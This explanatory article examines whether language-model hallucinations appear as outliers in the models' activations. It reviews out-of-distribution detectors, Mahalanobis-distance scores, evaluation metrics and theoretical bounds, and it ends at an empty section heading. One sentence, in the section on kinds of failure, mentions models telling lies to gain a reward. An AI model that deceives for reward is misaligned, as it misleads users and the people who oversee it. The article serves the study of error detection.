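# Are hallucinations out-of-distribution events inside a language model's representations?

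## Hallucination, activations and out-of-distribution detection

A hallucination is plausible output from a language model that is false or unsupported by the material the user supplied. The usual way to catch one is to check the text against an outside source. Another approach examines the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers it computes as it produces text. Some researchers suspect that these numbers look unusual when the text is made up, which would make a hallucination an outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) event. If they are right, software could flag an invented answer from the activations, without an outside source or a set of known errors to learn from.

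An invented biography shows what such software would have to catch. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, sent many models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies against his own life. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its 32 billion parameters), replied that he had earned a doctorate from the University of Lille in 2007 with a thesis on genetic algorithms. His real doctorate, on model-driven software engineering, came from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008. The reply also placed him in a research group that does not exist and credited him with software he had not written. A true biography could contain claims of all these kinds. Another open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten errors, while thirteen models made none. These counts rank the models only loosely, because they come from one subject and one judge.

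A single answer often mixes invented and true claims. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a ChatGPT reply containing the false claim that a Norwegian user had been convicted of murdering two of his children. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the same reply had the correct home town and the correct number and gender of his children.

The best current models hallucinate much less, but they still do it. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, the lowest hallucination rate among the listed models is 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. If a model with a 4% rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would have answered one or two of the other 40 wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest.

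### From prompt to activations

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design, the transformer, as a running sum. In every layer an attention block gathers information from the lists at the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current one. A feed-forward block then reads the updated list and adds a contribution of its own. In short:

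activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the embedding at the last position depends only on the word "is". A few layers later, attention may have brought in information from "capital" and "France", so the activation at that position can reflect the whole prompt.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token at each layer.

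After the last layer, the output layer turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3). The output layer holds one list of weights per token. To compute a token's logit, it multiplies the activation by that token's weights, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

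Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that this output layer is a linear classifier with the vocabulary as its classes. There are about a hundred thousand classes, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so the model always produces a next token, however strange the activation.

An activation with 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two coordinates give a point on a map. The distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, the same formula used on a flat map. A computer can therefore measure which activations lie close together and which lie far from the rest, even though nobody can picture the space. These distances are meaningful only within one model and, as a rule, one layer, because the same coordinate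 can carry different information elsewhere.

An answer produces one point per token at each layer, so a 50-token answer from the small Llama 3, which has 32 layers, gives 50 × 32 = 1,600 points. Anyone who builds a detector must decide which layers and tokens to read, or how to average them. Researchers can also use teacher forcing, which means running a model over text they supply, often from another writer or model, and recording what the model computes at each token.

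Studying a model's activations requires access to its internals, which companies rarely grant for their strongest systems. Most of the evidence on activations and hallucination therefore comes from open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

### Three failures under one name

The word "hallucination" covers at least three kinds of failure, and they differ in what a checker needs in order to spot them.

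*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for output that is not supported by a document the user supplied. In the paper's example, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This is a hallucination even though the Games did take place in Paris, because the question was about the document. Intrinsic hallucinations can therefore be identified by checking the output against the document alone.

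Other output, like the invented doctorate, contradicts world knowledge, and checking it requires an outside source. Bang and colleagues say that a model working from memory hallucinates only when its output is inconsistent with its training data, which they call extrinsic hallucination. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A model that repeats a false belief supported by its training text is not hallucinating either. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because the training data of most models are secret or too large to search. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition, in which a hallucination is a plausible falsehood. We use that definition here too, so a repeated misconception counts as a hallucination.

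A model can make a reasoning error without lacking any fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3; the correct answer is 1. Researchers disagree about how to classify such mistakes. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, count contradictions between reasoning steps as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues count any incorrect answer, so an arithmetic error gets the same label as an invented biography.

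Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, think it unhelpful to group such mechanisms together. They single out confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from misconceptions learned in training, lies told to gain a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, all of which can produce the same wrong answer every time.

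*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The link between measured uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and its strength varied widely with the kind of hallucination and the model. Interpreting a detection score therefore requires knowing which answers the researchers labelled as hallucinations.

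### Where out-of-distribution detection began

The idea of an out-of-distribution input comes from classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *CIFAR-10*, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including cats and trucks. A classifier trained only on these classes must still give a photograph of a kitchen one of the ten labels. All ten are wrong, but the classifier may assign a high probability to the one it picks.

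*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, the classifier gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%, so the probability can't be taken at face value to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

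Their detector flags an input if the classifier's probability for the top class falls below a threshold. This can work even when noise receives a high probability, because real digits tend to receive higher ones. When they showed the *CIFAR-10* classifier photographs of scenes, a randomly chosen *CIFAR-10* picture received a higher top probability than a randomly chosen scene 95% of the time. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the figure was 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

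Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished two problems. The first is detecting inputs from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photo of a kitchen given to a classifier of cats and dogs. The second is predicting when the classifier will get an ordinary input wrong, such as a blurred cat that it labels a dog. The same score helped with both, but the classifier's mistake doesn't by itself make the blurred cat out of distribution.

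Liu and colleagues extend the idea to language models. They compare hallucination to a classifier putting a familiar label on an unfamiliar picture, and say that detecting either error comes down to measuring the model's uncertainty. OOD detectors are hard to transfer, though, because many rely on statistics of the training data, such as the average activation, that are impractical to compute for a language model. A language model also has a hundred thousand or more classes, compared with at most a few thousand for a classifier, and may choose among them at random. Kang and colleagues add that a classifier makes one prediction per input, whereas a language model makes a new one at every token and can express a correct answer in countless ways.

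The classifier also has an obvious reference set, its training pictures, against which a new input can be judged typical or atypical. A language model has several possible reference sets, and the meaning of "out of distribution" depends on which one is used.

### How to score a detector

A detector scores each answer, with higher scores meaning more suspect. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

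Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct answers score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucination with each correct answer gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all four correct answers, and the other two each score higher than three. The hallucination therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

Farquhar and colleagues compared methods for detecting errors across 30 combinations of task and model, using open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and counting every incorrect answer as an error. Their own method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations labelled right or wrong, had an average of 0.69.

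AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, a detector that flags 80% of the hallucinations and 20% of the correct answers will flag 40 hallucinations and 190 correct answers, even though its AUROC could well be 0.85.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve when one discards the most suspect, which is closer to practical use. For example, a detector might rank four answers, from most to least suspect, as wrong, right, wrong, right. A perfect detector would discard both wrong answers first. The table gives the share of correct answers among those kept.

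| Answers kept | Perfect order | Detector's order | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

PRR is the detector's gain over random discarding, divided by the perfect detector's gain:

PRR = (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50) ≈ 0.57

Agnimo and colleagues compute the same ratio from the areas under the full curves. A PRR of 1 means perfect discarding, 0 means random discarding, and a negative value means that the detector discards good answers first. The ordering in the table has an AUROC of 0.75, so PRR and AUROC are not interchangeable. PRR can also be computed from graded quality scores, such as the proportion of supported claims in a long answer, whereas AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong.

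### The recurring test sets

Six collections of questions and texts supply most of the examples on which researchers test these detectors.

- Lin, Hilton and Evans's *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception.
- TriviaQA tests recall of trivia, for example which country has fado as its national music.
- CommonsenseQA poses multiple-choice questions that call for everyday reasoning.
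- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in arithmetic that take several steps to solve.
- HaluEval contains sound and hallucinated responses for a detector to tell apart.
- RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions that six models wrote from supplied material, in which human annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the material or lacks support in it.

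## What it would mean for a hallucination to be out of distribution

The case for treating hallucinations as outliers has four premises:

1. A model is reliable where its training data gave it ample support.
2. Hallucinations occur where that support is thin.
3. Thin support leaves the model's activations atypical.
4. Correct answers do not look atypical in the same way.

If all four premises hold, a score of how atypical an activation is will tend to rank hallucinations above correct answers. Each premise can have exceptions, but together they weaken this ranking. Suppose 80% of hallucinations come from thin support, 80% of those leave atypical activations, and all other hallucinations look typical. Suppose also that 20% of correct answers look atypical. Among 100 hallucinations and 900 correct answers, a perfect detector of atypical activations would flag 64 hallucinations and 180 correct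 answers.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is a common view. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), models are often reliable on data similar to their training data but may hallucinate on out-of-distribution data. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday.

However, abundant training text can itself cause errors, as Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking. Text about short distances usually goes with walking, and this association wins even though the car has to get there too. Hu and colleagues model such a prompt as a contest between a shortcut and the correct line of inference:

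P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (training frequency of shortcut / training frequency of correct inference) × (confidence in shortcut answer / confidence in correct answer)

If the shortcut is ten times as frequent in training and both confidences are equal, the wrong answer is about ten times as probable as the right one.

Across four model families, error rates on 500 everyday choices of this kind ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Another test used 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Models made many of their wrong choices even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain all the errors.

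A defender of the first premise could reply that the combination of cues was rare in training, although each cue was common. The formula assumes that the two competing cues, such as "50 metres" and "car wash", rarely appeared together, and Hu and colleagues expect the model to have learned which one matters where they did. But almost every prompt is a new combination of common parts, and models answer most of them well. Hu and colleagues recorded answers and not activations, so these errors might still involve unusual activations.

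A theorem supports the second premise. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must hallucinate arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts, at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in training. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance the next item will be new is about equal to the share of items in a sample that appear only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in training are each the only one about that person, roughly 20% of later birthday questions will be about someone whose birthday never appeared, and the model can only guess at those.

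Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share of one-off facts − 2 / (number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration

For a birthday, which has 364 possible wrong answers, the bound with a billion training examples and a 20% share of one-off facts is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.19, minus any miscalibration.

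This bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so thin support need not lead to a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also attribute hallucinations to models that fit a task badly, questions that are too hard to compute, and errors in the training text. They attribute the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" mainly to a bad fit, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which they assume had similar training data, spells the word out and counts correctly. Unfamiliar prompts, such as the question whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, are only one more cause on their list.

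The third premise faces a difficulty, because a network need not learn to represent differences that its training task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' activations landed almost entirely among those of the cats, and an outlier score based on distance from the familiar classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A language model learns from far more varied data, which should lead it to represent far more distinctions, but these may not include the one a detector needs.

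One objection to the fourth premise is that a subject is equally obscure whether the answer about it is true or false. Martin Monperrus's real doctorate from Rennes and his invented one from Lille involve the same rare name. If that name makes the activations unusual, it does so in both cases. The premise requires falsehood to have its own effect on the activations, in addition to any effect of rarity.

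### Five readings of the claim

"Hallucinations are out of distribution" can mean at least five things:

- The question is unfamiliar, meaning that little in the training data resembles it.
- The activation is far from the bulk of a reference set. The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the centre with each direction scaled by how much the set varies along it.
- The activation is sparse relative to its neighbours, meaning that its surroundings are emptier than theirs. The local outlier factor (LOF) measures this.
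- The activation lies near a decision boundary, where a small change would make a different token the most probable.
- The activation is shifted along a direction that tracks truth, with false statements tending to lie on one side and true ones on the other.

The second and third readings can give different answers. Suppose that, along one axis, half of the reference activations lie between −11 and −9 and the other half between 9 and 11. An activation at 0 is at the centre, but it is 9 units from the nearest reference activation.

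Only these two readings describe atypicality in the strict sense, in which a score compares an activation with a reference set and needs no examples of wrong answers. Unfamiliarity is a property of the question, and it may or may not show up in the activations. A decision boundary depends on the weights of the output layer, so one can measure the distance to it without a reference set. In many sentences "big" and "large" fit equally well, so an activation can be near a boundary and still have many others close to it. An activation far from all others can also be far from any boundary.

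Finding a truth direction requires statements labelled true or false. The false statements may form a cluster as large and dense as the true ones do, in which case a false statement is no more an outlier than a true one.

A method's name doesn't always show which reading it tests. Liu and colleagues adapted two detectors from OOD research, but one measures how well an activation aligns with the chosen token's output weights, and the other measures how close it is to decision boundaries. The detectors' success is evidence mainly for the fourth reading.

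### Typical of what?

The two strict readings also require a specified reference set. The pretraining text is the obvious candidate, but computing its statistics is impractical, and Liu and colleagues warn that a small sample could easily be unrepresentative.

One of their scores requires the average training activation, which they replaced with the point where all tokens' logits are as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model, that point is the origin, where every coordinate is zero. They tested both versions on CommonsenseQA, counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.66 with the origin and 0.63 with an average computed from the CommonsenseQA training questions. Because the better version didn't use an average of any data, its score is hard to interpret as a measure of how typical an activation is of the pretraining text.

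The model's own outputs are easier to collect, but they include its hallucinations. If a model gets 40% of a set of questions wrong, the wrong answers make up a large part of the distribution, so there is little reason to expect them at its edges.

A third option is to keep only correct outputs. Someone then has to check answers, although the detector still needs no examples of wrong ones. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, take this approach with scores based on the model's outputs instead of its activations. They sampled 20 answers per prompt and kept prompts for which at least 18 answers overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. A new prompt gets a p-value for each score:

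p = (1 + number of reference prompts scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of reference prompts)

If 19 of 999 reference prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, p = (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. A low p-value means that the new prompt would be unusual among those the model answers correctly. Their procedure combines several such p-values and limits the rate of false alarms, provided that the reference prompts are representative of the prompts the model answers correctly in use.

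Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a detector that draws a box around an image classifier's activations on its training images and flags anything outside it. Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across 54 test scenarios.

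Whether a hallucination counts as out of distribution can depend on the reference set. For example, the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains is probably typical of pretraining text and of the outputs of a model that repeats it. Compared with correct outputs alone, it might be an outlier, or it might resemble true statements about the brain.

The table uses pretraining text as the reference set. Its placements are plausible guesses that illustrate the four combinations.

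| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Typical activation | Paris is the capital of France. | People use only a tenth of their brains. |
| Atypical activation | Martin Monperrus earned a doctorate from Rennes in 2008. | Martin Monperrus earned a doctorate from Lille in 2007. |

An outlier score separates the rows of the table, but a hallucination detector has to separate the columns, so the score can serve as a detector only if most answers fall in the top left and bottom right cells.

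### Do OOD detectors catch a classifier's ordinary errors?

Researchers have studied the same mismatch in image classifiers, where they know both the training set and the right labels. Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated the detector by flagging every image from an out-of-distribution dataset and no others, using 27 such datasets and two classifier designs. Even when the out-of-distribution images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. The missed errors were all on in-distribution images.

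A perfect out-of-distribution detector also discards correct answers. One of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers labelled 94% of normal *CIFAR-10* test pictures correctly, and 80% after they doubled the pictures' brightness. If the brightened pictures count as out of distribution, a perfect detector discards four correct answers for every error. If they don't, it lets through the extra errors caused by the brightening. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch.

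Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, did so on a larger scale. They discarded answers step by step, starting with the most suspect, and averaged the error rate of the remaining answers across the steps. The table compares this average for Mahalanobis distance and for Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, the probability of the top class. Both were applied to one classifier trained on *CIFAR-100*, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

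| Test pictures | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Including unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Including new classes from another collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |

Lower is better, so Mahalanobis distance did best only in the last row. In the wider study, too, methods from OOD research did best when the pictures came from very different new classes, while simple probability scores generally did better in other cases.

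Part of the difficulty is that many directions in activation space are irrelevant. In four classifiers, Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for detecting a given collection of unusual pictures. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed to see the unusual pictures to choose the directions, and directions that helped with one collection could hurt with another. An activation in a language model has thousands of coordinates, and many may reflect topic, grammar or style. A general outlier score can't distinguish these from the coordinates that matter for truth.

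Uncertainty scores have a different weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold on the scores that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from a different collection, *SNLI*. Since the *SNLI* task is of the same kind, many of the classifier's confident answers may have been right, in which case accepting them was a failure of OOD detection but not of error detection.

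### Low density depends on the coordinates

One might hope that better statistics would solve the problem. Suppose a researcher knew exactly how densely familiar activations fill every region of the space. It would seem safe to call the emptiest regions atypical. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it isn't, because density changes when one describes the same points in different coordinates:

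density in new coordinates = density in old coordinates / local stretching

Suppose activations have a single coordinate. Ninety per cent of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other ten per cent evenly between 1 and 2, so the densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to 18 times its length, while leaving the second unchanged, lowers the first density to 0.9/18 = 0.05. The second stays at 0.1. The first region is now less dense than the second, although it was denser before and the stretching can be undone exactly.

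Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any distribution and any desired ranking of the points, some reversible change of coordinates makes the densities follow that ranking. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution, for instance as a bell curve, doesn't prevent such reordering, because in two or more dimensions a reversible change can swap a typical point with an atypical one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

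One remedy is to divide the density of the familiar data by the density of a chosen background set. Stretching the representation space changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to specify in advance what the outliers might look like.

The ratio is also a better guide than low density to whether data are unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on low density would rank −3 as more suspicious than 2, because −3 is rarer in familiar data. But −3 is rarer still in unfamiliar data. The value 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, whereas −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

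For language models, the theorem means that an activation's low density at some layer is not, on its own, evidence of error. Each layer represents the text in new coordinates, so an answer's activation can have low density at one layer and ordinary density at the next. Rotating the space or stretching it evenly along any direction does not change Mahalanobis distance, provided one recomputes the centre and the scaling. Uneven stretching, as in the example above, can still change it.

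### What defenders reply

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the coordinates a network learns are bad. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that density fails on raw pixels because backgrounds, colours and textures dominate there. They instead estimated density in the activations of pretrained image networks, using only familiar pictures and no labels. The average AUROC for spotting unfamiliar pictures was 0.93 with the network DINOv2 but 0.64 with MAE, which scored 0.41, worse than guessing, on one of the four test collections. Density can therefore work very well in learned coordinates, but how well it works depends heavily on the network.

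Even the critics accept that broad training helps too. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger networks trained on more data generally detect unfamiliar pictures better. But familiar and unfamiliar pictures still overlapped somewhat in the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation.

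Defenders can also point out that many hallucination studies already follow Guérin and colleagues' advice to evaluate a detector by whether the answers it flags are wrong, not by whether the prompts came from an unusual source. A detector that does well on such a test is useful regardless of why it works. But it shows that hallucinations are outliers only if its score also measures distance or sparsity relative to a stated reference set, and the result holds when true and false answers concern equally unusual subjects.

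## Distance from the bulk of activations

A direct way to test whether hallucinations are outliers is to measure how far each new activation lies from the centre of a reference set. Plain distance is a poor measure because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a deviation of 10 may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another.

### Mahalanobis distance and two variants

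Mahalanobis distance takes the usual variation into account:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new activation, μ is the average of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared deviations from μ, each divided by its coordinate's variance.

Suppose a two-dimensional reference set is centred at (0, 0), with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation between the dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 10²/100 = 1 for the point (10, 0) and 3²/1 = 9 for the point (0, 3). The second point is more atypical, although it is closer to the centre in Euclidean distance.

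The distance also depends on correlations between coordinates. Suppose both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the two coordinates usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of about 1.05, but (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20 because its coordinates have opposite signs, which is unusual under this correlation.

The formula models the reference set as a single cloud, so it misses gaps inside the cloud that neighbour-based scores can find. Ordinary variation along thousands of directions can also hide a small shift along one other direction.

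Some text is unusual, such as a string of part numbers, and its activations may lie far from every reference set. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the squared distance to a background set, usually general web text. An activation with a squared distance of 5,000 from the reference set and 4,900 from the background scores 100. One with distances of 4,600 and 4,100 scores 500, so it counts as more suspicious even though it is closer to the reference set. If both sets follow bell curves, the score depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio from the previous section.

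Outliers in the reference set inflate the covariance, which makes later outliers look normal. Robust density estimation is designed to limit this effect. It first compresses the activations to fewer dimensions, keeping the patterns that account for most of the variation, and then computes the centre and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the reference points.

### Detecting foreign documents

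Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied OOD detection to models that summarise or translate. Such a model has an obvious reference set, the documents in its training data for that task. As Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AP-OOD*, the detector averages the activations over all tokens of a document, or of the model's output, and measures the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the averages for the training examples. A system can then withhold its output when the distance is large, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation.

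They also found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles, a failure that such a detector should prevent.

Hofmann and colleagues trained PEGASUS-large, a summariser with about 570 million parameters, on BBC articles, then used it to compare the method with their own detector, AP-OOD. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing other documents from BBC articles using activations from the document itself.

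| Foreign documents | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Articles from other newsrooms | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Reddit posts | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chat conversations | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mahalanobis distance detected chats and Reddit posts almost perfectly. It was weakest on CNN and Daily Mail articles, even though the copyright notices appeared in summaries of CNN articles. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns its output a low probability, had an AUROC of only 0.42 on these articles, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Their summaries therefore tended to be more probable than those of BBC articles, perhaps because stock sentences such as copyright notices are easy to predict.

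Part of the problem is that averaging over tokens can hide the difference between familiar and foreign documents. For example, every familiar document might have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every foreign document has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages then lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish the two kinds. AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions. For each direction, it takes a weighted average in which the tokens farthest along that direction count most, then compares the result with the same kind of average over the training data. With equal weights and enough directions, AP-OOD reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

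Unfamiliar inputs were much harder to detect in English-to-French translation. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, AP-OOD still accepted 70% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

None of these tests measured whether the summaries or translations were correct.

### Scoring answers from a general-purpose model

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these distances could find bad answers from general-purpose models. The tests used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and eleven datasets. Three of the datasets call for summaries and eight for answers to questions, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions with long answers.

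They graded answers by accuracy, by overlap in wording with a reference text, or by AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another. They computed the PRR of each distance score from these grades and did not label answers as hallucinations.

Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and computed Mahalanobis, relative and robust scores for the answer as a whole. On most datasets the PRR was close to zero or negative, so discarding the most atypical answers was no better than discarding answers at random. The scores were useful only on GSM8K, and even there the probability the model assigned to its whole answer was more useful. Using activations from earlier layers did not help.

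Vazhentsev and colleagues made the distances more useful by computing one for each token and averaging the distances instead of the activations. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, two tokens at (0, 3) and (0, −3) have an average activation of (0, 0), which has a distance of zero. But each token has a squared distance of 9, so the average squared distance is also 9. Token-level Mahalanobis distance performed better than the whole-answer version on every dataset except SamSum, a chat summarisation dataset where all the methods did about equally well. It usually worked best in the middle layers.

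The size of the reference set may explain some of this gain. TruthfulQA supplied only 408 training answers, and each Llama 3.1 8B activation has 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the activations within each answer leaves 408 points, far too few to estimate how activations vary in every direction. Using each token's activation separately gives up to 52,224 points, since answers can be up to 128 tokens long, although tokens from the same answer are not independent.

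### Why the reference set had to be correct

Vazhentsev and colleagues did not have the models' pretraining data, and they doubted it would make a good reference set anyway, because a model may perform badly on parts of it. Instead they collected the model's answers to training questions and kept the tokens of answers that passed a quality test. For datasets with short or numerical answers, an answer passed if it exactly matched the right one. For the others, it needed an AlignScore above 0.3, a fairly low threshold on a scale from 0 to 1.

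The filter helped consistently, most of all on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, where it raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3. An artificial example shows how a filter can matter this much. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with right answers centred on 0 and wrong answers centred on 3, both with a variance of 1. The table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance of the average right answer and the average wrong answer from three reference sets.

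| Reference set | Average right answer | Average wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, 60% of them wrong | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| All answers, 10% of them wrong | 0.05 | 4.03 |
| Right answers only | 0 | 9 |

The activations are the same in every row. When most answers are wrong, the centre shifts towards them and right answers become the outliers. The score works without a filter when wrong answers are rare. This may be why Guérin and colleagues gained so little from a similar filter on image classifiers, which make few mistakes on their own training images.

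The large gains on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA therefore count against the version of the OOD claim in which wrong answers are scattered around the edge of everything the model writes. If they were, leaving them out of the reference set should make little difference. The results better fit a narrower version, in which wrong answers tend to be unlike the model's own good answers to similar questions. This is still a claim about distance from a reference set, but it would be equally true if wrong answers formed a compact group of their own, as in the example. In that case, the natural tool is a classifier that separates the two groups.

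The filter also weakens the practical case for scores that need no examples of wrong answers, because sorting a model's answers to find the correct ones also identifies wrong ones, and a probe could be trained on both.

A picture of a kitchen can be called out of distribution for a classifier because the classifier's training pictures, though curated, define what it has learned. A set of good answers to medical questions is also curated, but it defines only what a researcher has chosen to accept.

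### Training on the distances

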